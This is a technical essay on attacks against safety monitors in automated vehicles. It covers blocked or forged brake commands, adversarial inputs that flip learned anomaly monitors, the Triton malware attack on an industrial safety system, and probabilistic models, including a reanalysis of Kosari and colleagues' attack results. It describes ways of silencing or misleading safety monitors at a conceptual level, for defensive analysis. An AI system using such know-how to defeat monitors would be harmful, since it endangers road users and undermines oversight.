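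The car can compare the braking that the monitor requested with the deceleration it measures, but this reveals a blocked emergency command only during the emergency. If detection takes 0.3 seconds, a car moving at 30 m/s travels 9 metres in that time. Detecting the block also helps only if the car has another route to the brakes. A brief brake test before each journey would find a broken connection, but not malware that allows the test and blocks hard braking at speed.

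The safety case can no longer assume that the car will brake when the monitor decides it should. Evidence about the monitor's decisions remains true, but it can make the case look stronger than it is. For example, the simulated tests of the Munich monitor measured its braking decisions, so they could not reveal a problem between the monitor and the brakes.

Regulation 155 is also less strict about messages inside the car, where brake commands normally travel, than about messages from outside. It requires the vehicle to verify that messages from other vehicles and roadside equipment are authentic and unaltered, but says only that manufacturers "should" consider measures to detect malicious internal messages.

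### Braking as the attack

A monitor that can override the controller and stop the car also gives an attacker a way to stop it. Suppose the car brakes at 8 m/s² from 30 m/s with the road ahead clear, and a driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The following car hits it at a closing speed of 12 m/s, or 43 km/h.

An attacker can make the monitor misfire with a forged brake command, a phantom obstacle or a changed setting. The last row of the RSS table shows that if the monitor is set as though the front car could stop almost instantly, it would require a gap of 159 metres at a speed where the common two-second rule gives 60. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that this setting is the same as treating every vehicle ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible.

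The car would register that it had braked, but it might have no good way to detect that the braking was unnecessary. The controller's object list would show an empty road, as it would if the controller had missed a stopped car and the monitor had braked correctly. If the controller could veto the monitor whenever it detected no obstacle, the monitor would be useless when the controller missed one, which is the case it exists for. Under such an attack, the false-alarm rate from testing no longer holds, and neither does the claim that needless interventions rarely hurt anyone.

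Stopping gently can also leave passengers at risk. In spring 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries and attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction".

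During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. These figures come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the American magazine Fast Company. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop and take turns at junctions with dead traffic lights, but many froze, and the remote staff who could have helped them were overloaded. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed the fire crew on its way to the burning substation that had caused the blackout.

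Neither event was reported as an attack, but both show what an attacker could achieve by triggering the emergency stop across a fleet, even if no car hit anything. They also show that stopping and asking for help, which is sensible for one car, can fail when hundreds do it at once.

Repeated false alarms can do lasting damage if they lead the manufacturer to make the monitor less sensitive. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* measures the hazard that remains when a monitor is in use. An attacker who makes the monitor disrupt driving more often gives engineers a reason to accept more of that hazard.

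Suppose, using invented figures, that a monitor's errors lead to two crashes per 100 million kilometres, one because it missed a danger and one because it braked for nothing. An attacker then makes needless braking ten times as frequent, which raises the total to 11. The engineers respond by raising the monitor's threshold until needless braking returns to its old level, but coverage drops from 0.99 to 0.95, so crashes from missed dangers rise from one to five. The change is sensible because it cuts the total from 11 to 6. But if the attack stops and nobody restores the old threshold, the car still has about five crashes, compared with two before the attack.

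Ford's decision to have its cruise control ignore stationary vehicles at high speed shows that this pressure exists even without an attacker.

### Small changes that switch off a learned alarm

Designers have a good reason to use machine learning in the monitor itself, because simple rules miss some dangers. Cheng and colleagues compared their learned monitor with earlier ones on Apollo in a simulator. When they allowed false alarms in 5% of safe moments, it recognised 30 to 38 percentage points more of the moments before a crash than the best alternative did. (A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for a monitor with direct control of the brakes.)

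An attacker can sometimes flip the output of a learned monitor with a very small change to its input. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested this on simulated artificial pancreases, which deliver insulin automatically to people with diabetes. The monitor received the sensor readings and insulin commands and was meant to stop commands that could lead to harm. The attack changed each input slightly in the direction that most increased the monitor's error. In one example, the monitor classified a situation as unsafe with 93.39% confidence before a minute change to the input, and as safe with 99.98% confidence after it.

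A confidence score therefore gives no warning of such an attack. However, the attacker needed full access to the network's structure and parameters, which somebody might get by buying a car and extracting its software.

Accuracy in normal use was also a poor guide to robustness. In one of the two simulators, a network with a memory of recent readings was slightly more accurate than one without. When the researchers added random noise to the sensor data, its accuracy score fell by 36.8%, compared with 9.1% for the simpler network.

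Zhou and colleagues then trained the networks to respect medical rules, for example that reducing insulin may be dangerous when blood sugar is above its target and still rising. This cut the share of outputs that flipped by up to 54.2% on average. The improvement is worthwhile, but even at best an attacker could still cause nearly half of the original flips. The measure counts flips in both directions, so it does not give the share of alarms that an attacker could suppress. A monitor that used only the rules was much less accurate, even without an attack.

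Monitors that check for unfamiliar scenes have a similar weakness. Such a monitor scores each image and treats the scene as familiar if the score reaches a threshold, so an attacker only has to push the score across that threshold. *HALO* (2025) describes two hypothetical scenarios. A car might keep its speed in dense fog because the monitor accepts the image as normal driving conditions, or it might slow down needlessly because the monitor flags an ordinary road as abnormal.

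*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 monitors of this type, all built for image classifiers. Its overview lists two as partly resistant to attack and none as fully resistant. The experiments tested whether the monitors could detect images altered to fool the classifier. Attacking the monitor directly is a different problem, and the paper cites earlier work in which slightly altered versions of unfamiliar images easily got past many such monitors.

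None of these experiments gives a success rate for a monitor in a car. An attacker on the road would have to produce the right small change through a camera or lidar, or already be inside the car's network. But the results are enough to reject an argument that the alarm works under attack because it worked on the test set. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which is about radio networks, examines designs that switch to a safe controller. The guarantees known to its authors assume that the monitor makes either no errors or random ones. An attack can replace a small, measurable failure rate with a sudden loss of the guarantee.

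A monitor that keeps learning poses another problem for premise 5. Cheng and colleagues search for driving situations that their monitor misjudges, then retrain it on them. Each round produces a monitor that nobody has verified yet. An attacker with a copy of the monitor could use the same search to find its blind spots.

### Triton, an attack on an industrial safety system

Attackers have targeted a safety system in at least one real attack. In June and August 2017, they used malware called Triton against a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The FBI published it on the day a US court unsealed an indictment over the attack. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

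The attackers targeted the plant's safety instrumented system, a set of controllers that shuts the plant down in an emergency. Its role is roughly that of a safety monitor in a car. The attackers entered the company's office network, moved from there to the network that ran the plant, and then reached the safety system. Their malware added its own instructions to the controllers' running software in memory, which gave the attackers complete remote control of the controllers.

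The attackers could have made the safety system do nothing in an emergency. Instead, bugs in the malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. An investigation then found the malware. The attackers later broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

Three lessons from this attack apply to vehicles. The safety system was separate from the equipment that ran the plant, but the attackers still reached it, so having a separate monitor is weak evidence for premise 5. They changed the software in memory, which a check of the stored program at start-up could miss. The plant's operators found out because the attackers made mistakes, which a safety case cannot count on.

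The altered controllers would have caused no physical damage until the plant entered a dangerous state. Attackers might have to cause that state themselves or wait a long time for it. On the road, traffic produces dangerous situations anyway, so an attacker who disables the monitors in a large fleet only has to wait. The FBI also notes that Triton worked only on one controller model with a small range of software versions. That limits an attack on industrial plants, but thousands of cars may run the same version of the same monitor.

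Other parts of the Triton case do not apply to cars. The plant had a safe state to go to and staff to investigate, whereas a car that shuts down may be in the middle lane of a ring road. The plant's controllers also had a physical key switch that had to be in its "program" position before anyone could change their software. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised operators to remove the key and to display an alarm whenever the switch was in that position. A driverless car that receives updates overnight has nobody to turn a key, and because those updates arrive over a network, it cannot follow the FBI's advice to keep safety systems on isolated networks. A well-resourced group carried out Triton, so the attack is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do to a car.

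### What is known about real attacks on vehicles

Evidence about attacks on vehicle perception and monitors comes mainly from researchers using their own equipment, recorded data or simulators. Several well-publicised failures of automated vehicles on public roads, including those in Wuhan and San Francisco, have reported causes other than attacks. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove into work zones (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

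These cases leave open whether anyone has attacked a vehicle's perception or monitor on the road. The Wuhan police gave no details of the malfunction, and a silenced monitor or a suppressed lidar echo can leave the same traces as an ordinary fault. Regulation 155 lists the deletion of a vehicle's event logs as a separate threat, so an attacker who can alter the monitor may also be able to remove the evidence. Engineers who need an attack rate for a safety case therefore cannot infer a low rate from the shortage of confirmed attacks.

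## A probabilistic model of attacks on perception and on the monitor

Engineers can't get an attack rate from records of real attacks, but they can assume one and calculate the consequences. A probabilistic model puts the car in one of several states, such as "clear road" or "hazard overlooked", and gives each change of state a rate or a probability. The output is the chance of an accident within a given number of driving hours. Kosari and colleagues built such a model to find out which attacks on perception and the monitor do the most harm. They added the attacks to an earlier model that had none, and many of their results depend on choices made in that earlier model.

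### Motorway hazards without an attacker

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) models a car that meets road hazards at random. At any moment the car is in one of six states: clear road, hazard seen at once, hazard overlooked, hazard seen late, false alarm or accident. The calculation stops when an accident occurs.

The car either sees a hazard at once or overlooks it, and perception may notice an overlooked hazard late. In each case, the hazard ends in either a clear road or an accident. The time spent in each state follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving a state in the next second is the same however long the car has been in it. This simplification lets software solve the model exactly in seconds, whereas simulating enough random journeys to reach similar accuracy would take days.

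The hazard rate comes from HighD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Popov and colleagues used only driving at 100 to 130 km/h. They counted a hazard whenever a car would hit the one in front within 5 seconds if the front car braked and the rear car accelerated at 2 m/s². More than 16,000 moments met this definition. On average, a hazard lasted 4.2 seconds and the next one began 18 seconds after it ended, which gives a rate of 197.4 hazards per hour of hazard-free driving.

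Most of these hazards are ordinary moments of close following that human drivers handle without thinking. A car that drives for 9,100 hours, the longest period in the study, meets well over a million of them. The chance that any one hazard leads to an accident therefore has to be extremely small.

The exponential distribution fitted the recordings poorly, and Popov and colleagues say it would fail a formal test. The poor fit matters little for their main results, because over thousands of hours the number of hazards depends almost entirely on the average gap between them.

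The data on perception came from a different source. The researchers trained a lidar object detector on part of a public driving dataset and used the rest to measure how long the detector missed objects. These misses lasted from a few frames to about 50. For the probability of missing a hazard in the first place, they tried several values, most far below the 1% they cite from earlier work.

The model uses a range of small assumed probabilities that a hazard turns into an accident, because the paper had no data on how often this happens. These assumptions affect the results most.

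### A formula that reproduces the results

A short formula comes close to the full model if false alarms are left out:

P(accident by T) ≈ 1 − exp(−λT[(1 − m)q + m·r])

The symbols mean:

- T: the number of driving hours
- λ: the number of hazards per hour, 197.4
- m: the chance that perception overlooks a hazard
- q: the chance that a hazard ends in an accident although the car saw it at once
- r: the chance that an overlooked hazard ends in an accident, whether or not perception notices it late

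The term in square brackets is the average chance that a hazard leads to an accident. Multiplying it by λT gives the expected number of accidents, and the exponential converts that number into the probability of at least one accident. The expected number has the same form as the product formula for a controller and its monitor.

The table compares the formula with the results that Popov and colleagues report for 9,100 hours.

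| m | r | q | Formula | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1.8% | almost 2% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 8.6% | 8% |
| 0 | any | 10⁻⁶ | 83% | more than 80% |
| 0 | any | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 97% | almost 100% |

The formula slightly overstates the number of hazards, because in the model a new hazard can begin only after the last one has ended. Each cycle of clear road and hazard takes about 22.4 seconds, so the car meets about 160 hazards per hour. With that figure, the first and third rows become 1.4% and 77%. The formula fits one other reported result less well. For m = 10⁻³, Popov and colleagues give an accident probability above 30%, but the formula reaches that level only when r is about twice the value in the table, near the top of the range they tried.

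The paper uses q for the chance that an imperfect safety monitor fails on a given hazard, and concludes that q must be below one in a million. The formula suggests a stricter limit. The paper's benchmark for a human driver is one severe accident per 100,000 hours. At 197.4 hazards per hour, a car that matches this benchmark can have at most one severe accident per 20 million hazards or so, which makes a q of one in a million about 20 times too high.

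Perception can fail more often than that, because most overlooked hazards end harmlessly. If the monitor never fails on hazards that the car sees (q = 0) and r is 10⁻⁴, the car meets the benchmark as long as it overlooks no more than about one hazard in 2,000. At the 1% rate from earlier work, it overlooks about 20 times that many.

The expression m·r also allows a direct comparison of overlooked and mishandled hazards. If a car overlooks one hazard in 100, and each overlooked hazard has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident, the car is about as dangerous as one that sees every hazard and mishandles one in a million.

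False alarms made almost no difference in the study, largely because Popov and colleagues assumed that at most one in 100,000 false alarms causes an accident.

### Why longer blindness made no difference

Popov and colleagues also varied the average time a hazard stays overlooked from 0.8 to 3.2 seconds, and the accident probability did not visibly change. Delays ten times longer had no visible effect either.

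The extra 2.4 seconds would matter a great deal on a real motorway, because a car travelling at 115 km/h uses up about 77 metres of stopping room in that time. The model does not capture this because its formula leaves out how long a hazard is overlooked. It fixes the accident probability for each hazard in advance, so when an overlooked hazard ends, the car has the same small chance of an accident whether perception missed the hazard for a moment or for half a minute.

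The result therefore follows from how the model works and is not evidence that short and long blindness are equally dangerous. Popov and colleagues suggest that developers need not estimate the delay precisely. That would be bad advice for anyone worried about attacks, because an attacker may be able to keep an object hidden for as long as necessary.

One simple fix is to give accidents their own rate, a per hour, while the hazard is overlooked. If this blindness ends at rate s per hour, the chance that an accident comes first is a/(a + s), which is close to a/s when a is much smaller than s. Doubling the average duration of blindness, 1/s, then roughly doubles the chance of an accident.

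The model also uses one hazard rate for every road. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with eight driving conditions, which combine whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling faster or slower than 15 m/s (54 km/h), and whether it is braking for a hazard. Accidents above that speed count as serious and those below it as minor. The rates come from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads with complex intersections, at speeds of up to 80 km/h.

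The newer model does not include attacks, but its structure would suit them, because an attacker who waits at an intersection exposes the car to different hazards from those on an open road. The model also accounts for crashes that happen even though the car has seen the hazard, for example when another vehicle cuts in too closely. Part of q therefore comes from crashes that no monitor could prevent.

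### Adding an attacker

Kosari and colleagues added a second, much smaller model to the one from 2022. The new model has two states, with the car's software either intact or compromised. Attacks arrive at a rate of 0.1 per hour and half of them succeed, so the software stays intact for 20 hours on average. The recovery rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, so recovery takes 10,000 hours on average, which is more than a year of non-stop driving. Further attacks have no effect while the software is compromised.

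With these figures, the car is compromised for about 80 of its first 100 hours and for 99.8% of the time in the long run. Kosari and colleagues acknowledge that the attack rate and the success probability have no empirical basis. An attack every ten hours would be extraordinary for a real car. The experiments are best read as describing a hypothetical car that somebody has already compromised and nobody repairs.

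A successful attack makes one or more of the car's components less reliable. Kosari and colleagues identified five ways this might happen and called them vulnerability modes, by analogy with the failure modes that safety engineers list for ordinary faults.

| Mode | What the attack makes worse | Factor in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chance that perception overlooks a hazard | 10 |
| 2 | How long a hazard stays overlooked | 1,000 |
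| 3 | The monitor's failure rate when perception sees the hazard at once | 10 |
| 4 | The monitor's failure rate when perception overlooks the hazard | 10 |
| 5 | The monitor's failure rate when perception sees the hazard late | 10 |

A printed pattern that confuses a neural network would be an example of mode 1, and changing the braking figure in a distance rule such as RSS would be an example of mode 3. Kosari and colleagues chose the factors to make accidents at least ten times as likely at the point of attack, so the factors are not estimates of any such attack's effect.

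Before any attack, the car overlooks 5% of hazards, far more than in the main cases of the earlier study. For a hazard that the car sees, the parameters include an accident rate of 0.001 per hour and a recovery rate of 856.3 per hour. If accident and recovery are competing events, the accident happens first about 1.2 times in a million, which is close to the value of q that gave an accident probability above 80% in the attack-free study.

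Kosari and colleagues ran seven experiments. The first was a baseline with attacks supposedly disabled, the next five each used one vulnerability mode, and the last used all five modes together.

### The published findings

Attacking the monitor in mode 3 had by far the largest effect of any single mode. Making the monitor fail ten times as often on hazards that the car had seen raised the accident probability after 100 hours from the baseline of 0.42% to 14%. Attacking in any one of the other four modes left it at 0.42%, and the curves were impossible to tell apart on the graph.

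When the attack used all five modes at once, the accident probability after 100 hours exceeded 90%, far more than the sum of the five separate effects.

Kosari and colleagues explain the ranking by the barriers that an attack must overcome. The car detects 95% of hazards immediately, so an attack that changes the monitor's response takes effect nearly every time. The other monitor attacks take effect only in the 5% of cases where perception misses the hazard. Making perception miss more hazards does little by itself if most missed hazards still end harmlessly, but no protection remains when an attacker removes all the barriers together.

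They conclude that ranking the modes can show designers where to spend a limited security budget, and that analysing one failure at a time can be seriously misleading. Accidental failures of separate components rarely coincide, but an attacker who has broken into a car has no reason to tamper with only one.

Both lessons are reasonable, but the baseline behind the figures has a problem.

### A baseline that becomes safer with time

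A car whose condition does not change should accumulate accident risk at a steady rate. If its accident probability is 0.42% after 100 hours, it should be about 32% after 9,100 hours. The published baseline reaches only 0.79%. More than half of that risk falls in the first 100 hours, and the hourly risk then stays about 100 times lower.

The hazard model could not cause this, because hazards come and go within seconds at constant rates. The attack is the only slow process. The numbers fit very well if attacks were still happening in the baseline and a successful attack *prevented* accidents.

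Suppose the car has accidents at a rate of 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ per hour while its software is intact and none while it is compromised. The software stays intact for 20 hours on average, so the accident probability from that period is

20 × 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0042

Afterwards, the car recovers occasionally and is intact about 0.2% of the time. The accident rate over the remaining 9,000 hours is therefore 0.002 × 2.09 × 10⁻⁴, or about 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which adds another 0.0037. The total is 0.0079, which matches the published value.

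The next table gives a fuller calculation with the same assumption. It uses the attack and recovery rates that Kosari and colleagues list and fits only the accident rate, to the value at 100 hours.

| Driving hours | Published baseline | Accidents only while intact | Same car, never attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.417% | 0.417% | 2.1% |
| 1,100 | 0.461% | 0.461% | 21% |
| 5,100 | 0.626% | 0.627% | 66% |
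| 9,100 | 0.791% | 0.792% | 85% |

The calculation also reproduces the six published values not in the table to within about 0.1%. The fitted accident rate is plausible, since with 160 hazards per hour the listed parameters imply a rate between 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for an intact car, depending on how dangerous overlooked hazards are.

A likely cause appears in the description of the experiments. Each vulnerability mode has a scale factor that multiplies a rate or probability after a successful attack. Kosari and colleagues write that they started with "all the above parameters set to 0" and then activated them one at a time. A multiplier must be 1 to have no effect. If the factors were really 0, a successful attack would reduce the car's accident rates to zero.

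This would also explain why the other single modes seemed harmless. In the experiment for mode 1, perception overlooks half of all hazards after an attack instead of one in 20. Yet the published accident probability matches the baseline to within 0.000001 at every time from 100 to 9,100 hours. That would make sense if the overlooked hazards' own factors were 0, so that these hazards could no longer cause accidents. The same reasoning covers modes 4 and 5. Mode 2 raised the accident probability by about 0.6% of the baseline value, which this explanation does not account for.

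The earlier, attack-free study provides an independent comparison, in which a car with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident per seen hazard had an accident within 9,100 hours in more than 80% of cases. The car in the attack study meets hazards at the same rate, overlooks far more of them and has a slightly higher chance of an accident per seen hazard, yet its published accident probability is about 100 times lower. The earlier study would lead us to expect the 85% in the last column of the table.

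This is inferred from the published numbers, and only examining the model itself could confirm it. Zero may have been just a label for "switched off" in the text, with the software treating it differently, but then some other mechanism would have to make a car safer after 20 hours, at exactly the rate at which attacks succeed.

The university's repository entry for the paper by Kosari and colleagues carries no correction notice, and Kosari's profile at City, University of London lists no later publication. Kosari's doctoral thesis, *Cyber-Resilience of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025), returns to the subject and models how a vehicle behaves under attack and with different defences. Its abstract does not mention correcting or rerunning the 2022 experiments.

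### What neutral factors would change

If the inference is right, the monitor attack raises the probability of an accident within 100 hours from about 2%, the figure for a car that nobody attacks, to 14%. That makes an accident about seven times as likely, not more than 30 times as likely, as the published baseline suggests.

The 14% should hardly change. In mode 3 the relevant factor was 10, so the car could still have accidents after an attack. Seen hazards then cause accidents at roughly 1.8 × 10⁻³ per hour, which over about 80 compromised hours gives a probability of 14% whether the other factors are 0 or 1.

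The formula can roughly predict the results of a rerun for the other modes. Seen hazards account for about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ of the intact car's accident rate of 2.09 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. The rest must come from the eight or so hazards it misses each hour, which makes r about 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. The estimates below use that value and set every unused factor to 1.

| What changes after a successful attack | Published probability at 100 hours | Rough estimate with neutral factors |
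|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42% | 2.1% |
| Perception overlooks ten times as many hazards (mode 1) | 0.42% | 3.6% |
| Overlooked hazards are ten times as likely to end in an accident (modes 4 and 5 together) | 0.42% for each mode | 4.2% |
| The monitor fails ten times as often on seen hazards (mode 3) | 14% | 14% |
| All of the above | not tested | 28% |

No attack is negligible in these estimates. Mode 1 raises the accident probability by about 70%, and modes 4 and 5 together double it. A designer who followed the published ranking might leave the vehicle unprotected against these attacks.

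The effect of mode 2, the longer blindness, is much harder to estimate. The listed recovery rate for an overlooked hazard is 1,000 per hour, so recovery takes 3.6 seconds on average. Slowing recovery by a factor of 1,000 would raise that average to an hour. If each hazard has a fixed chance of causing an accident, as in the attack-free study, the longer blindness adds no risk. If accidents happen at the listed rate of 0.01 per hour while the car is blind, an overlooked hazard has about a 1% chance of ending in an accident. The car would then have roughly a 50% chance of an accident within 100 hours, and mode 2 would be far worse than the attack on the monitor.

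Neither version is realistic. At 160 hazards per hour, a car blinded for an hour on a motorway would overlook a long series of hazards, each with its own risk, rather than a single hazard for the whole hour.

The thousandfold delay probably also explains much of the jump to more than 90%. With neutral factors, the four tenfold changes together give only about 28%. If the accident rate applies throughout an hour of blindness and is also ten times higher, each overlooked hazard has about a 9% chance of ending in an accident. The car meets its first overlooked hazard within minutes of the attack, so an accident within 100 hours becomes almost certain.

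### Which conclusions survive

The warning about combined attacks still holds, because it follows from the product m·r. If perception overlooks ten times as many hazards and each overlooked hazard is ten times as dangerous, that part of the accident rate increases a hundredfold. In the estimates, the three changes made separately would add a total of about 15 percentage points to the accident probability, but together they add about 26. The excess is much smaller than a jump from "negligible" to above 90%.

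This combination is also the most realistic attack on a car whose monitor shares the controller's sensors, because the same false data increases both m and r, even though in the model they look like separate exploits that an attacker must carry out one by one.

The ranking of the monitor above perception survives only for the parameters that Kosari and colleagues chose. A tenfold increase in q adds 9(1 − m)q to the average accident chance per hazard, and a tenfold increase in m adds 9m(r − q). The second is larger whenever

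m·r > q

With m at 5%, attacking perception is worse than attacking the monitor if an overlooked hazard is more than 20 times as likely to end in an accident as a seen one. In the reconstructed model it is only about three times as likely, so attacking the monitor is worse. Some of the values tried in the attack-free study made it 100 times as likely, and at that ratio attacking perception would be worse.

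Three seems far too low for a car without a separate monitor. If perception overlooked every hazard, the car in the reconstructed model would have one accident in about 1,600 hours of driving, only three times as many as when perception overlooks 5%. A real car travelling at more than 100 km/h would almost certainly crash much sooner if it never noticed traffic slowing down ahead. The figure could be right only if a monitor with its own working sensors caught almost every hazard that perception missed. That is premise 4, which a model of attacks ought to test.

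Using the same factor of ten for both components also ignores how much worse an attacker could make each one. Perception that already misses 5% of hazards can get at most 20 times worse. A monitor that mishandles about one in a million of the hazards that perception detects could get thousands of times worse if an attacker disabled it, although a working controller would still brake for many of those hazards. This potential for a much larger increase is a better reason to protect the monitor than the 14% figure, and it does not depend on the faulty baseline.

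The model provides no evidence about attacks that make the car brake needlessly. Kosari and colleagues set the rate of false alarms to zero and left them for future work, so premise 6 does not enter their results. Such attacks could greatly increase the accident rate. If an attacker caused one needless emergency stop per hour and one stop in 1,000 led to a crash, those crashes alone would be nearly five times as frequent as all the accidents of the intact car.

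Rerunning the seven experiments with factors of 1 would take little effort, because the software solves the model in seconds. Running them with several values of r, and with a chance of an accident that grows with the length of the blindness, would be even more useful, because those two choices determine which attack is worst in the model.

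## Other ways of modelling the attacks

Kosari and colleagues had to assume how often attacks occur and how much harm a successful one does, and their ranking depended on those assumptions. Other researchers have used different inputs to model attacks on vehicles, and most did not include a rate of attack. They address narrower questions, so each of their methods can support only part of the safety argument.

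### Simulating a platoon with one compromised car

In a platoon, several vehicles drive close together and coordinate by radio. *Statistical Model Checking for the Analysis of Attacks in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernardeschi, Fagiolini and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack on a platoon of four cars. Each car sends its position, speed and acceleration to a computer in the mobile network, which calculates the acceleration each follower needs to keep an 11-metre gap. In the simulation, network delays vary randomly, averaging 33 milliseconds each way, and the leader follows one of three driving patterns, chosen at random.

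Thirty seconds into the run, the first follower starts to report false data. The attack adds a slow wave of height A (in m/s²) to the car's true acceleration and alters the reported speed and position to match. In one run with A = −0.08, the car seemed to be farther back than it was, so the controller moved it forward until it hit the leader, and the cars behind piled up. With A = +0.08, the car fell farther and farther behind, but nothing crashed.

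The researchers built the model in UPPAAL, a tool for checking systems whose behaviour depends on time. Its statistical version runs many random simulations and counts how often a stated property holds. The researchers used it to estimate the probability that every gap stays within 1.65 metres (15%) of 11 metres for the first ten seconds of the attack. They did this for a range of values of A and published the results as curves. They concluded that very small values of A do not affect safety.

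That conclusion holds only for the ten-second window. The formula for the false position includes a term that changes by about 1.6 × A metres every second. With A = −0.01, the false position drifts by 16 centimetres in ten seconds, well within the limit. But if the controller keeps the *reported* gap at 11 metres, the real gap shrinks at the same rate and disappears after about eleven and a half minutes.

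The output is the probability that the gaps go wrong, given this attack. It could contribute to premise 1, the rate of dangerous situations, if engineers also knew how often the attack occurs. The simulated cars have no safety monitor, so the study provides no coverage figure. Engineers could test premise 4 by adding a monitor and comparing a version that measures the gap directly with one that uses the reported positions.

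Starting the attack at a fixed time also avoids the risk, raised by Bernardeschi and colleagues, that a very rare attack might not appear in any simulated run. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) explains that UPPAAL uses a standard statistical bound to calculate the number of runs from the required margin of error. At 95% confidence, that bound gives 738 runs for a margin of 5 percentage points, but nearly 2 trillion for a margin of one in a million, which a one-in-a-million event would need.

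### Attack trees, with and without probabilities

An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and breaks it down into steps. The attacker must complete every step below an AND node, but only one below an OR node. An attack-defence tree adds countermeasures.

Suppose the goal is to change the monitor's settings, and that the attacker has two routes. The probabilities here are invented:

- **Malicious update:** steal the signing key (0.02) AND get the altered update past the manufacturer's release checks (0.5). Both succeed with probability 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.
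- **Workshop:** compromise a dealer's diagnostic tool (0.1) AND defeat the monitor's check on its settings (0.2). Both succeed with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02.

Either route is enough, so the attacker succeeds with probability 1 − (0.99 × 0.98), or about 3%. If a new defence stops 90% of the workshop attacks that would have succeeded, the total falls by only 60%, to 1.2%, because the defence does not affect the update route.

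These chances are for one determined attacker. *Defense in Depth* (2019) extends the calculation to several attackers by treating them as independent. If a hundred attackers each have a 3% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. Real attackers share tools and copy each other, so the independence assumption is doubtful.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along a route also assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025) instead gives a chain of steps the likelihood of its least likely step. In the example, this gives the update route a probability of 0.02 and the workshop route 0.1, and raises the total from 3% to about 12%. Using the minimum is correct if anyone who can manage the hardest step can also manage the others,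 which may be nearly true for a well-funded group.

Mollah, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Evaluating Vulnerabilities of Connected Vehicles Under Cyber Attacks by Attack-Defense Tree*, avoid probabilities. Their tree has eight basic attacks, including a malicious firmware update, a rogue roadside unit and forged commands to the brakes or steering. They give each attack a vulnerability index from 0 (most secure) to 1 (most vulnerable):

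- With no countermeasures, the index is 1.
- With one or two, it is the larger of 0.5 × (1 − n/5) and 0.5 × β.
- With three or more, it is the larger of (1 − n/5) and β, divided by 3.

Here n is the number of countermeasures, and β ranges from 1 for no intrusion detector to 0 for the most advanced kind.

The existing defence against forged brake and steering commands is command authentication, with no detector. The index is therefore the larger of 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 1, which is 0.5. The proposed improvements are a plausibility check on commands and a simple detector with β = 0.67. These lower the index to 0.22 if the detector counts as a third countermeasure, but only to 0.34 otherwise.

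The formula counts countermeasures without measuring how well they work, so a poor one lowers the index as much as a good one. The researchers also chose the weights themselves. An index of 0.5 does not mean that half of the attacks succeed. A safety case can use such a tree as a checklist for premise 5, to show that somebody has considered each known way to alter the monitor, but it cannot use the index to calculate an accident rate.

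### Copulas and the dependence between failures

The product and the minimum are the two ends of a range that statisticians describe with copulas. A copula is a function C that combines the separate probabilities of two events into the probability that both happen. If the first event happens by time t with probability u and the second with probability v, then

P(both by time t) = C(u, v)

Such a function exists for any pair of random quantities (Sklar's theorem). C(u, v) is uv for independent events and the smaller of u and v for events that coincide as often as possible. Other copulas have a parameter that sets the strength of the dependence.

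Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, apply this to a driver-assistance unit that can suffer both a random hardware failure and a successful cyber attack. In one of their cases, the probability of a hardware failure within 200 hours is 0.001825 and the probability of a successful attack is 0.441. The chance of both depends heavily on the dependence parameter ρ:

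| Dependence | Probability of both within 200 hours |
|---|---|
| Strongly negative (ρ = −0.65) | 0.0000037 |
| None (ρ = 0) | 0.000805 |
| Strongly positive (ρ = 0.65) | 0.001813 |

The first and last figures differ by a factor of nearly 500, although the two separate probabilities are the same in every row. An engineer who tests hardware and security separately could not tell which row applies.

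In this calculation, strong dependence shifts hardware failures to the attacked units but leaves the total probability of hardware failure at 0.001825. At ρ = 0.65, a compromised unit has a 0.41% chance of hardware failure and an uncompromised one about 0.002%, which makes the uncompromised unit far more reliable than its manufacturer rates it. If attacks really damage hardware, they should raise the total. Li and colleagues have a second model in which this happens, but they chose the factors that set the size of the increase.

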